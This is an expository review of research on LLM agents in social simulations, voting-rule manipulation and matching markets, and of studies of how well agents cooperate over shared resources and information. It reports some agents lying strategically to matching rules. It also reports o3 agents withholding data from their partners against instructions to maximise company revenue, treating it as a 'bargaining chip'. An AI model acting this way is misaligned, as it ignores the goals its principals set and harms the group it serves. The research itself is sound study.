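In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested how much group outcomes depend on the model and the wording. They added one sentence about a behavioural tendency to every agent's profile and compared the result with an otherwise identical simulation without that sentence. Across four simulated worlds, 12 of the 23 tendencies reliably moved the outcome in the direction the researchers had predicted.

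Their most thorough test used the four-player game from the first section, over ten periods in which players could also pay to punish one another. They ran it with 268 combinations of model and wording. Without an added sentence, agents contributed something in 84.8% of their decisions. Adding a sentence that told them to choose whatever left them with the most credits lowered that share by 78.6 percentage points. This sentence had a large effect in every wording, and in all four models it had the largest effect of any added sentence.

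Other results depended on where a sentence appeared in the profile or how it was worded. "You put in about what you expect the others to put in" and its variants raised the contribution rate by 12 points at the end of the profile, but by only about 4 near the beginning. A stated dislike of earning less than others had no clear effect on average, because half of its 26 wordings raised contributions and the other half lowered them. A researcher who tested only one wording could have confidently reported an effect in either direction.

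The agents also failed to reproduce an important human finding. In the original experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, people's contributions fell over time when they could not punish one another and stayed high when they could. The LLM agents could punish, but the share of decisions to contribute still fell from 88.6% in the first three periods to 79.2% in the last three. About half of their punishments (52%) targeted players who had given at least the group's average, and players did not contribute more after being punished. A designer who relied on these agents could easily conclude that letting citizens penalise free riders does not increase contributions enough to justify the expense.

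Sometimes a simulation gives the expected result for the wrong reason. In another simulation, players changed groups every period, and a sentence telling them to copy the people around them raised contributions by 1.76 credits. The increase appeared in the first period, before anyone had seen another player's contribution, so cooperation spreading from player to player could not explain that initial rise. The agents had apparently read the sentence as a reason to give more. Liu, Shang and colleagues found this by checking the record of individual actions, and any simulation of an institution should include the same check.

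### Training data, variety and wording

Critics of simulated subjects often point out that a language model may have read about the experiment it is supposed to predict. Hewitt and colleagues answer this concern for survey experiments by showing that predictions stayed accurate for studies that were not yet public when the model's training data ended. But a new survey experiment usually resembles many old ones. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, and the match between the models' ratings and people's fell significantly, by an amount that varied between models. A new institution may differ from the training data much more than a reworded scenario does. Researchers can at least disguise standard games so that a model can't succeed by reciting textbook results.

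Critics also complain that simulated people vary too little. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) accept this in their position paper, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, and suggest remedies such as prompts based on interviews. Park and colleagues showed that interviews and surveys help with attitudes. Fine-tuning may help too. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and their best model's predictions for new studies became 36% more aligned with the distribution of human responses. But neither remedy produced a realistic mix of selfish and generous players in the economic games.

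Sensitivity to prompts is the easiest problem to address. Researchers can run many wordings on several models and report how much the results vary, which costs little compared with recruiting people. This shows which results depend on the wording, but it can't show that results which hold up are true of people, because all the models may share the same mistake.

### Where simulated people are useful

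Simulation seems most useful for deciding what to test on people. Suppose a city has 20 candidate rules whose real effects follow a normal distribution. A perfect test would, on average, pick a rule 1.87 standard deviations better than the average candidate. A simulation whose predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects would pick one 1.59 standard deviations better, and even a correlation of 0.4 would give 0.75. The lower correlation may be more realistic, because Hewitt and colleagues compared effects from very different experiments, whereas variants of one rule tend to be more alike and so harder to rank. A sensible designer would test the best few candidates on people instead of adopting the simulation's top choice, especially after a long search, which favours rules that score well because of flaws in the simulation.

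Simulated people can also help with pilot tests, for example by revealing confusing instructions or an obvious loophole in a rule. A loophole they find is worth closing even if they behave unrealistically in other ways, because the designer can check directly that it exists. If they find none, that is only weak evidence that people won't find one.

Researchers can also combine simulations with real responses. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) analyses when this makes experiments more precise. In a simple version, a city surveys 100 residents, simulates them and 10,000 others, and corrects the simulated average by the mean gap between real and simulated answers among the 100. This removes any error that all the simulations share. The gain in precision depends on how well the simulations track individuals. If real and simulated answers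 have a correlation of r and the number of simulations is very large, the best correction of this kind reduces the variance of the estimate to about 1 − r² of what it would be with the survey alone. At the digital twins' correlation of 0.2, surveying 100 residents becomes about as precise as surveying 104 without simulations. At 0.6, it would be about as precise as surveying 156.

The evidence does not support using simulations to replace trials, or to estimate how large a reform's effect will be, which groups it will hurt, or which of two similar rules is better. Park and colleagues and Liu, Shang and colleagues also reject using their simulations in place of evidence from people. Most of the successful predictions concern how someone answers a question within minutes of reading it, but people who live under a tax or a voting rule have years to learn how it works, discuss it with each other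 and look for ways around it.

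## Voting rules against voters who learn to manipulate

Voters manipulate a voting rule when they submit ballots that differ from their true preferences to get a better result. LLMRule's search could not detect manipulation because it replayed old ballots. If simulations can identify rules that resist manipulation, they will help designers even if they don't imitate real people closely. But if better reasoners manipulate more, a rule that works now may fail as voters, or the AI systems that advise them, get better at reasoning.

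### Why every voting rule has a weakness

The Borda rule gives points for each position on a ballot. With four candidates, a first choice earns 3 points, a second choice 2, a third choice 1 and a last choice none. Suppose five voters have these preferences:

| Voters | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 4 | B, A, C, D |
| 5 | B, C, D, A |

If everyone votes honestly, B beats A by 12 points to 11. But if voter 1 submits the ballot A, C, D, B, then A still has 11 points and B drops to 10, so A wins. Voter 1 gets a better result by pretending B is the worst candidate.

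Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this problem extends beyond Borda to every voting rule that meets four conditions: voters may rank the candidates in any order, at least three candidates can win, the ballots alone determine a single winner, with no lottery, and no voter is a dictator whose first choice always wins. Under any such rule, there is at least one set of preferences for which some voter gains by misreporting their own.

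Each condition matters, because a rule that breaks one can leave voters with no reason to lie. With only two candidates, a majority vote is safe from manipulation. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is also safe, because a voter's ballot has no effect unless it is drawn. Nokia's *Designing fair elections for intelligent agents* explains that dictatorship is safe because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's ballot counts.

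The theorem guarantees only that a profitable lie sometimes exists. It leaves open how often one exists and how hard it is to find.

### The hope that manipulation would be too hard to compute

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick began to study manipulation as a computing problem. Their work raised the hope that a rule could be manipulable in theory but safe in practice, because voters who can't work out which lie would help them may as well be honest. Bartholdi and James Orlin then showed that the single transferable vote, now known as Instant Runoff when there is one winner, resists manipulation in this sense. Later researchers proved that manipulating Nanson's rule to elect a chosen candidate is NP-hard.

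This protection is weak. The proof for Nanson applies when the number of candidates can grow without limit, but most elections have only a few. A computer that knows the other ballots can try every possible ranking. There are 6 ways to rank three candidates, 720 ways to rank six and about 3.6 million ways to rank ten.

NP-hardness also concerns only the worst cases, so voters can still manipulate an election with a rule of thumb that usually finds a false ballot that helps them. More capable voters weaken the protection from NP-hardness further, because they can handle longer lists of candidates, while the typical committee still chooses between three or four.

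Lack of information may be a better barrier to manipulation. Voter 1 could safely rank B last only because they knew the other four ballots. If voter 4 had also planned to lie, the trick might have failed.

### Training 100,000 networks to manipulate

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured how well neural networks could manipulate without seeing the other ballots. In each simulated election, a network voted on behalf of one voter and everyone else was honest. The network received the value that its voter placed on each candidate, plus one of six kinds of information:

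- how many first choices each candidate had
- the order of the candidates by first choices
- which candidate would win each head-to-head contest
- the winning margin in each head-to-head contest
- the order of those margins by size
- who would win if everybody voted honestly

During training, a program with access to all the ballots worked out which rankings would have been best for the voter, and the network learned to choose one of them. Holliday and colleagues then tested the network on new elections. They measured profit as the voter's gain from casting the network's ballot instead of an honest one, divided by the difference in value between the voter's favourite and least favourite candidates. If voter 1 values A at 1, B at 0.6 and D at 0, changing the winner from B to A gives a profit of 0.4. Profit is negative if the network's ballot leads to a worse result for the voter than an honest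 one. For comparison, the researchers calculated the profit of an ideal manipulator that knew every ballot and always found the best response.

They repeated this for all 29,952 combinations of eight voting rules, six electorate sizes from 5 to 21 voters, three to six candidates, all six kinds of information and 26 network sizes. They also used three methods of generating voters and repeated some of the training, so they trained over 100,000 networks in total. In the first method, voters had completely random preferences. In the second, voters and candidates had positions on a two-dimensional map, and voters preferred nearby candidates. The third produced rankings that varied around a shared one.

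| Rule | How it chooses a winner | Resistance to the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first choices | Low |
| Borda | Most points for position | Low |
| Black's | Whoever beats every rival head-to-head; otherwise the Borda winner | Low |
| Instant Runoff | Repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices | High when information is limited |
| Nanson | Repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores | High with voters on a map; networks profited with the other two kinds |
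| Stable Voting | Narrows down the Split Cycle winners to reduce ties | Much higher with 11 voters than with 10 |
| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat in any head-to-head contest | Among the two highest overall |
| Split Cycle | Drops the narrowest win in each cycle of majorities, then elects whoever remains undefeated | Among the two highest overall |

Larger networks could exploit more of the rules. Quite small networks learned to manipulate Borda, but Stable Voting required bigger ones. With random or similar voters, sufficiently large networks gained by manipulating all eight rules, including Nanson, which is NP-hard to manipulate. They needed to know only who would win each head-to-head contest. With voters on a map, even the best networks could not gain by manipulating Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle. As the number of candidates rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator gained more,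 but the networks captured a smaller share of that gain.

### Why some rules resisted

Borda is easy to manipulate because its scores are simple to estimate. A candidate's Borda score equals the total votes it would receive across its head-to-head contests. In the five-voter example, A would get 3 votes against B, 4 against C and 4 against D, for a total of 11. A network given the head-to-head results can therefore estimate roughly who is leading, and often needs only to rank its favourite's main rival last. Access to the exact margins substantially increased the gain from manipulation only under Borda and Black's, which fits this explanation.

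Instant Runoff is harder to manipulate because the result depends on the order in which candidates are eliminated. First-choice counts don't show where an eliminated candidate's votes will go, and head-to-head results don't show who will be eliminated first. An ideal manipulator can trace every transfer, and gains more against Instant Runoff than against some of the other rules. The networks had only part of the data needed to trace the transfers.

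The networks' difficulty was probably in recognising when to lie and which lie would work, since useful lies do not seem to be scarce. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* includes five-voter elections in which one voter could profitably lie. In these elections, a random ballot improves that voter's result 29.9% of the time under Instant Runoff, compared with 12.8% under Borda.

Even so, networks that knew only who would win if everyone voted honestly gained 30–40% as much as an ideal manipulator under Instant Runoff. With the same information under Minimax and Split Cycle, they gained almost nothing or did worse than if they had voted honestly.

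Those two rules probably do best because both elect any candidate who beats every rival head-to-head. If that candidate is B, a voter who prefers A already gives A full support against B, and can't add to it by lying. The voter can only help a third candidate, C, beat B, hoping to create a cycle in which C beats B, B beats A and A beats C. Holliday and colleagues think such opportunities are rare and hard to learn to exploit. One difficulty they point out with this explanation is that Stable Voting elects the same candidates when there is no cycle, but resisted manipulation less well with voters on a map. In the five-voter example, A beats every rival, so A wins under both Minimax and Split Cycle, and no voter can gain by lying.

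With six candidates, a poll of first choices helped the networks manipulate the vote very little, except under Plurality. A committee that uses a ranked method can therefore probably publish such a poll without much risk, but publishing head-to-head results would help manipulators.

### What the networks mean for the two claims

This study supports both the hope that simulations can find better ways to govern and the worry that more capable agents make coordination harder. It used simulation, without any human data, to rank eight voting rules by their resistance to manipulation. Because the ranking depends largely on the arithmetic of the rules, it should apply fairly well to human voters. It is useful to a small committee choosing between Borda and Minimax.

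Larger networks exploited more rules when the rules, information and number of voters were held fixed. Testing whether more capable agents make coordination harder requires this kind of controlled comparison, although this one measures the manipulator's profit and not the group's welfare. The choice of rule can also depend on how capable the simulated manipulators are. Instant Runoff looks much safer against a network given a poll than against an ideal manipulator, so a designer who tested it only on weak manipulators could underestimate how vulnerable it would be once voters had better data.

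Network size is a narrow kind of capability, since each network practised a single task on about 600 batches of 512 elections. No committee member has that much practice, but a member could consult a network that does. Holliday and colleagues also had only one voter lie at a time, so they did not test what happens when a group of voters coordinates or when everybody lies.

A designer could instead train the voting rule against manipulators. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to choose winners who produce high welfare. In one experiment, about 20% of the voters are strategic, and a second network writes their ballots. Depending on the version, these voters know only their own preferences, know everybody's preferences, or know the result of an honest vote. Such training could prepare a rule for stronger manipulators than a designer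 would think of, but voters would find its results much harder to check than a Minimax count.

### Language models as voters

Early LLM voters were more inconsistent than strategic. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) found that the choices of GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 depended on the voting method and the order of the options.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a more recent but small model, showed little strategic skill in a class experiment at Stanford. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes how thirty students each trained an agent to vote for them on shareholder proposals. The agents matched their students' own votes 62% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. The agents then joined a simulated legislature in which they could buy one another's votes with tokens. Many wasted tokens buying votes from agents that already agreed with them. One agent sold its vote on the issue its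 student cared least about and spent the proceeds on the other issues, but the organisers say this may have been a fluke.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* offers a more exact test. The model receives its own preferences, the other four ballots and the voting rule. A program tries every possible ballot to determine whether a profitable lie exists and which lie is best. Only half of the 600 elections can be manipulated, which makes it possible to distinguish skilled manipulators from voters who lie indiscriminately. The model votes in each election under four different prompts: a request to vote honestly, a request for the best possible result, a reminder that honest voting is important, and an instruction to act as an expert in voting theory. The published benchmark includes scores for simple baselines, such as random voting, but none for language models.

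### Language models in matching markets

The best measurements of strategic misreporting by LLMs come from matching, in which a rule uses rankings instead of prices to assign people to places. Suppose three schools, X, Y and Z, have one place each. Pupils 1 and 2 want X most and Y second, pupil 3 wants Y most and X second, and all three want Z least. X gives pupil 1 the highest priority, and Y gives pupil 2 priority over pupil 3.

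Under the Boston mechanism, each school permanently accepts its highest-priority applicant in the first round, and rejected pupils then apply to their next choice. If all three pupils rank the schools honestly, pupil 1 gets X, pupil 3 gets Y and pupil 2 gets Z. But if pupil 2 lists Y first, pupil 2 gets Y and pupil 3 gets Z.

Under deferred acceptance, schools accept applicants only provisionally. If pupil 2 is honest and X rejects them, they can still displace pupil 3 at Y, so they don't need to lie. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the pupils, meaning that no pupil can do better by lying, whatever the others do.

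*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* tested five matching rules on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents applied for five places in simulated job, high-school and nursery markets, and every agent knew everyone's preferences. The table compares how often agents and people reported their true rankings. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance modifies standard deferred acceptance by cancelling applications that displaced someone else without helping the applicant. In random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in a random order.

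| Rule | Strategy-proof for applicants? | Honest LLM agents | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The human figures come from earlier experiments. The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because they use the same preferences and the same explanations of the rules.

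Under the Boston mechanism, the agents lied far more often, and those who lied mostly got a place they liked as much or more. Their gains often left other agents worse off. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, lies frequently backfired, so agents willing to manipulate were not always good at it.

The agents were not perfectly rational. Under top trading cycles, a strategy-proof rule in which applicants in effect swap their priorities, Gemini agents were honest only about 70–90% of the time. Agents also lied slightly more in the job market than in the school markets, although the underlying problem was the same. Some named a mechanism and its best strategy when the instructions had mentioned neither. Their honesty may therefore depend partly on descriptions of famous rules in their training data, and they might respond differently to a newly invented rule.

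Good rules still helped these agents coordinate. A matching is stable if no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents negotiated in random pairs, the figure never exceeded 60%.

Weaker models make more mistakes even when reporting honestly is the best strategy. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on deferred acceptance and on a second-price auction. The highest bidder in this auction wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. For items worth at most $49, the models bid too little by an average of $0.50 to $5.30, depending on the model. When the price instead rose step by step and bidders only had to decide whether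 to stay in, the average shortfall was $0.10 to $1.20.

In deferred acceptance, these models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Explaining that a rejection simply sends the application to the next choice reduced this to 0.2%. Prompting them to think about what other participants would do or believe made their play worse overall. A group of more capable models already played almost honestly, so such explanations could not help them much.

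More capable agents therefore seem more likely to report honestly under a strategy-proof rule, but more likely to lie profitably under a rule such as Boston or Borda.

### Does manipulation make the group worse off?

A profitable lie benefits the liar by definition, but its effect on everyone else can go either way. In the Borda example, the outcome depends on how many voters lie. Here, voters 1–3 can lie by submitting A, C, D, B, and voter 4 by submitting B, C, D, A:

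| Who lies | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11 | 12 | 6 | 1 | B |
| Voter 1 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 2 | A |
| Voters 1 and 4 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 | B |
| Voters 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 5 | C |

Voter 1's lie makes A win instead of B, and three of the five voters prefer A to B. The group loses slightly if welfare is measured by the honest Borda score (11 instead of 12), but gains if it is measured by how many people prefer the winner to the alternative. When voter 4 retaliates, B wins again.

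The result in the last row is much worse. All five voters prefer B to C, yet C wins because both sides raised C on their ballots to push down their main rival. This is a failure of coordination as well as honesty. If voter 1 had known the other ballots, they could have elected A by submitting A, B, D, C. So better information might prevent the worst results of manipulation, even though it makes manipulation more common.

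Matching theory gives a clearer estimate of the possible damage. *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* (Ortega, 2025) compares honest reports with equilibrium play in large school-choice markets with random preferences and priorities. If everyone is honest, about 63% of pupils get their first choice. In every equilibrium, this share slowly falls towards zero as the market grows. Pupils with low priority at popular schools apply to safer ones instead and displace other pupils, who then have to do the same.

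The average placement depends on which equilibrium the pupils reach. With 1,000 pupils and 1,000 single-place schools, the average pupil gets roughly their 7th choice if everyone ranks schools honestly. The best equilibrium gives a result of the same order, but in the worst, the average pupil gets roughly their 145th choice. These figures are only orders of magnitude, based on the natural logarithm of 1,000 (about 7) and 1,000 divided by that logarithm (about 145). The calculation assumes that everybody knows everybody else's preferences and priorities, which no real family does, so it is a better guide to what might happen if very well-informed AI agents filled in the forms than to what families would do.

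Manipulation also affects who gains. *Playing on a Level Field* (2018) compares sincere and sophisticated students under the Boston mechanism and deferred acceptance, and finds that almost any pattern of winners and losers is possible in large markets. A designer therefore can't assume that replacing a manipulable rule will always help sincere participants.

### The price of strategy-proof rules

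An obvious response is to use strategy-proof rules, under which no one gains by lying. In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to replace the city's school assignment mechanism with deferred acceptance. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) supported the change with detailed records of families' choices. Under strategy-proof rules, participants don't have to guess what others will do, and the rules should keep working as participants become more capable.

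For elections, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limits this option, because a strategy-proof rule has to give up one of the theorem's conditions. One such rule, drawing a ballot at random, would give A a 60% chance of winning in the five-voter example, but in a town of 100 people it would also give a candidate with one supporter a 1% chance of becoming mayor.

When the choices lie on a line and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal, a group can do better by adopting the middle proposal. Suppose five people want tax rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, so the group adopts 30%. The person who wants 40% gains nothing by asking for 90%, because 30% is still in the middle. If the group used the average instead, the same exaggeration would raise the rate from 30% to 40%, which is what that person wanted. But many decisions involve several issues at once and don't fit on a line. The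 rule also takes no account of how strongly people feel.

Strategy-proof matching also has drawbacks. Ortega's analysis implies that deferred acceptance, like Boston in equilibrium, gives first choices to a shrinking share of pupils as the market grows, because it has to respect the schools' priorities. Random serial dictatorship ignores priorities and gives about 50% of pupils their first choice, compared with 63% under Boston if pupils are honest. In New York City's high-school match, which used deferred acceptance, about 5% of students could have had a school they preferred without making any other student worse off.

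The efficiency-adjusted version of deferred acceptance was designed to recover such losses. It isn't strategy-proof, but people were more honest under it than under the standard version (about 70% compared with 55%), so a designer could reasonably prefer it for human applicants. The LLM agents were instead more honest under the standard version (95% compared with 87%). If families delegate their applications to agents like these, the case for giving up strategy-proofness for efficiency weakens.

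## Whether more capable models cooperate better

Larger networks manipulated more voting rules, but each network served a single voter, regardless of the effect on the others. More capable agents might also make coordination harder in groups whose members would all gain by showing restraint or helping one another. Researchers have tested language models in many such situations since 2024, and the first results suggested that stronger models cooperate better.

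### Five fishers and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishery version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good.

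When the lake is full, it holds 100 tons of fish. The five agents can catch 50 tons between them, and the other 50 will grow back to 100. Each agent can therefore take 10 tons a month, or 120 over the year. If each takes 20 in the first month, the lake is empty and nobody catches anything again.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three settings with the same arithmetic: the fishery, a shared pasture and a polluted river. Eight of the 13 models in their main results never sustained the resource for the full year. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it in 8 of its 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4 Turbo with 6.

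The failures look more like bad planning than greed. In separate tests, Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a sustainable catch on its own and to work out how much the group could safely take. Each model's scores correlated strongly with how long its groups survived. Communication also helped, as overuse of the resource rose by 22% when the researchers stopped the four best models from talking.

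They also added one sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the stock would shrink the next month. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where asking "what if everybody did that?" is a test of whether an action is acceptable. Average survival rose by four months. But the sentence also gave agents the sustainable limit, so they didn't have to calculate it themselves.

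The arithmetic seems to have mattered a lot. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran the fishery with 12 models, and only GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept it from collapsing. GPT-4o survived every run without the extra sentence, but each agent caught only 71 of the possible 120 tons. With the sentence, each caught 116. These agents were already holding back, so the sentence probably helped by showing them how much they could safely catch. The weaker GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without the sentence and got a perfect score with it.

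Curvo and colleagues then tested a version with the same arithmetic but a different story, in which housemates have to clear away rubbish before it makes their home unliveable. Of the 11 models they tried in both versions, three survived every run in the fishery and eight survived every run in the house. Llama-2-13B, an old and small model, had emptied the lake in a month even with the extra sentence, but it kept the house habitable for the full year. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, as people do with household chores. A model's score in the fishery is therefore a poor measure of any general ability to cooperate.

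Strong models could also teach weaker ones. When one GPT-4o-mini joined four copies of DeepSeek-V3, it took too much in the first month, agreed to cut back after the others objected, and the lake survived. With three GPT-4o-minis and two copies of DeepSeek-V3, the lake collapsed before talking could help.

### Reasoning models in contribution games

GovSim rewards planning because an agent that empties the lake also hurts itself. A single round of a contribution game gives a selfish player no such reason to cooperate, so it is a useful test of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

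Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave each member of a group of four 100 points, to contribute or keep. The game doubled contributions and split them equally, so a contributor got back 50 of its own 100 points. Each model made the choice 100 times:

| Company | Contributions without reasoning | Contributions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96 (GPT-4o) | 20 (o1) |
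| Google | 100 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 2 (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 23 (V3) | 0 (R1) |
| Anthropic | 99 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 93 (the same model with extended thinking) |

Contributions fell in every row, but by very different amounts. Claude with reasoning still contributed four times as often as DeepSeek-V3 without it.

Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason step by step before choosing. Its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% when it had to take 15 steps. In one trial, the last step it generated was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The instructions hadn't told it to pursue its own interest or anyone else's, only that the best strategy, the level of trust and any future interaction were uncertain. The model may have treated the exercise as an economics problem with a textbook answer.

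This lowered the groups' earnings when they played ten rounds. Four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o agents it played with, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. GPT-4o also gave less over the rounds. With two copies of each model, cooperation began at 57.5% and settled below 50%. In the fishery, the better cooperators had improved the worse one, perhaps because those agents could talk, while the agents here could see only what the others gave.

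In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In every round, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the group with sanctions could spend one token to give another member one token or take three away from them.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 never free rode, which the researchers defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The reasoning model o1-mini free rode 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%. Llama contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in the experiment that inspired this one (18.3). The o1-mini agents chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time, whereas 93% of the people in the earlier experiment had joined it by the end.

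DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23 of 100 single games in Li and Shirado's study, but here it gave an average of 14.3 of its 20 tokens. In this game it could give part of its endowment, build on earlier rounds and face punishment, and any of these might explain the difference.

### When helping costs nothing

Agents can gain by free riding in all of these contribution games, so one that gives nothing may just be playing well. Yadav and colleagues designed a task that rules out this explanation. Ten agents work for 20 rounds at a fictional company with 100 pieces of information, each initially held by one agent. Every agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece, and it keeps a copy. The instructions tell every agent to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate.

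The best policy is easy to see. An agent should ask for everything it lacks, send whatever anyone asks for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Each task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 200 tasks. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of that average.

| Model | Agents do everything | A program sends all requests | A program answers all requests |
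|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

The paper title *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* fits the results for OpenAI's o3 but not those for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 completed a third as many tasks as the weaker o3-mini, and still did worse than o3-mini when Yadav and colleagues ran 10 or 30 rounds or used 20 agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more than twice as many tasks as the weaker Flash.

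Across all eight models, capability did not predict performance. The correlation of 0.16 mentioned in the first section could easily be chance (p = 0.71). The study measured capability using Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which chatbot's answers people prefer. Eight models are too few to settle the question, because the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. The title's claim is true of some pairs of models, but the study doesn't establish it as a general rule.

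### Unwilling or unable?

A group can score badly because its agents don't help each other or because they don't ask for help. Yadav and colleagues tested these two causes separately by automating one side of the exchange. The agents only have to answer requests and submit finished tasks when a program sends all the requests, and they only have to ask and submit when a program answers them all.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was bad at asking. It reached 86% when a program asked on its behalf, but only 26% when it had to ask for itself and was certain to get an answer. The o3 agents were bad at sharing instead. They reached 95% when a program shared for them, so they could clearly do the rest of the job, but only 15% when they had to do the sharing themselves.

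The agents' private notes support the same conclusion for o3. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 notes for language about withholding information, bargaining with it or putting one's own tasks first. They found such language in 39% of o3's notes and in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip", although the simulation has no market and bargaining only delays everyone's work.

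The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini. Unwillingness to share would not easily explain why its output fell from 50% to 17% when a program sent the requests, since it had already been sharing enough to reach 50%. Only 0.1% of its notes mention withholding. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, down from 95%. Perhaps the many automatic requests distracted it. Distraction may also explain some of o3's trouble, since it submitted only 43% of its ready tasks in this condition.

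Small changes to the set-up helped a great deal. Spelling out the best policy in three short instructions raised GPT-5-mini from 79 tasks to 157 and DeepSeek-R1 from 94 to 166. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of a task's value, raised o3 from 34 tasks to 100. Hiding the other agents' earnings doubled GPT-4.1-mini's low output but reduced Claude's by 15%, possibly because Claude had used the information to coordinate.

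The large effect of the bonus suggests that o3 had been acting as if its own revenue was the goal, regardless of its instructions. But the bonus also works partly as a clearer instruction, because an agent can infer from it that its employer wants it to share. Even with the bonus, o3 completed only half as many tasks as the simple program.

### Newer models and scarcer resources

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Gregory Rehm of Meta tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of the fishery called GovSim-SelfGovern. The agents propose laws as short programs, preview each law's effects, and vote.

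Each agent now needs 7 tons of fish a month, so five agents need 35 tons, and an agent starves if its catch and savings fall short. A full lake of 100 tons can supply 50 tons a month. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrinks to 56 tons, so it can supply only 28 tons a month, enough for four agents.

When fish were abundant, groups got through 12 months with no starvation in 21 of 40 runs without laws and in 30 of 40 runs where they could make laws, which is the rise of 22.5 percentage points mentioned in the first section. The p-value is 0.035 for this comparison alone, but 0.21 after correction for the study's six comparisons, so the benefit is promising but not established. In the harshest version, the laws made almost no difference (1 success in 40 compared with none).

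The larger model in a family did not always do better. With plenty of fish and no laws, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in three of five runs and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in none, but Mistral Large 3 succeeded in none and the smaller Mistral Small 4 in three. The Mistral Large agents never overfished, but they were so cautious that some of them starved even though the fish stock stayed healthy.

Under fatal scarcity, the agents understood that fewer members would need fewer fish, and they often proposed laws to expel someone but then voted them down. Across all three levels of scarcity, laws whose preview named a victim passed 1.6% of the time. To find out why, Rehm took one real law and varied when it would take effect. Voters approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove at once, and 55% when the removal would come later and the preview named nobody. Two-thirds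 of those who voted on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most of them knew about it.

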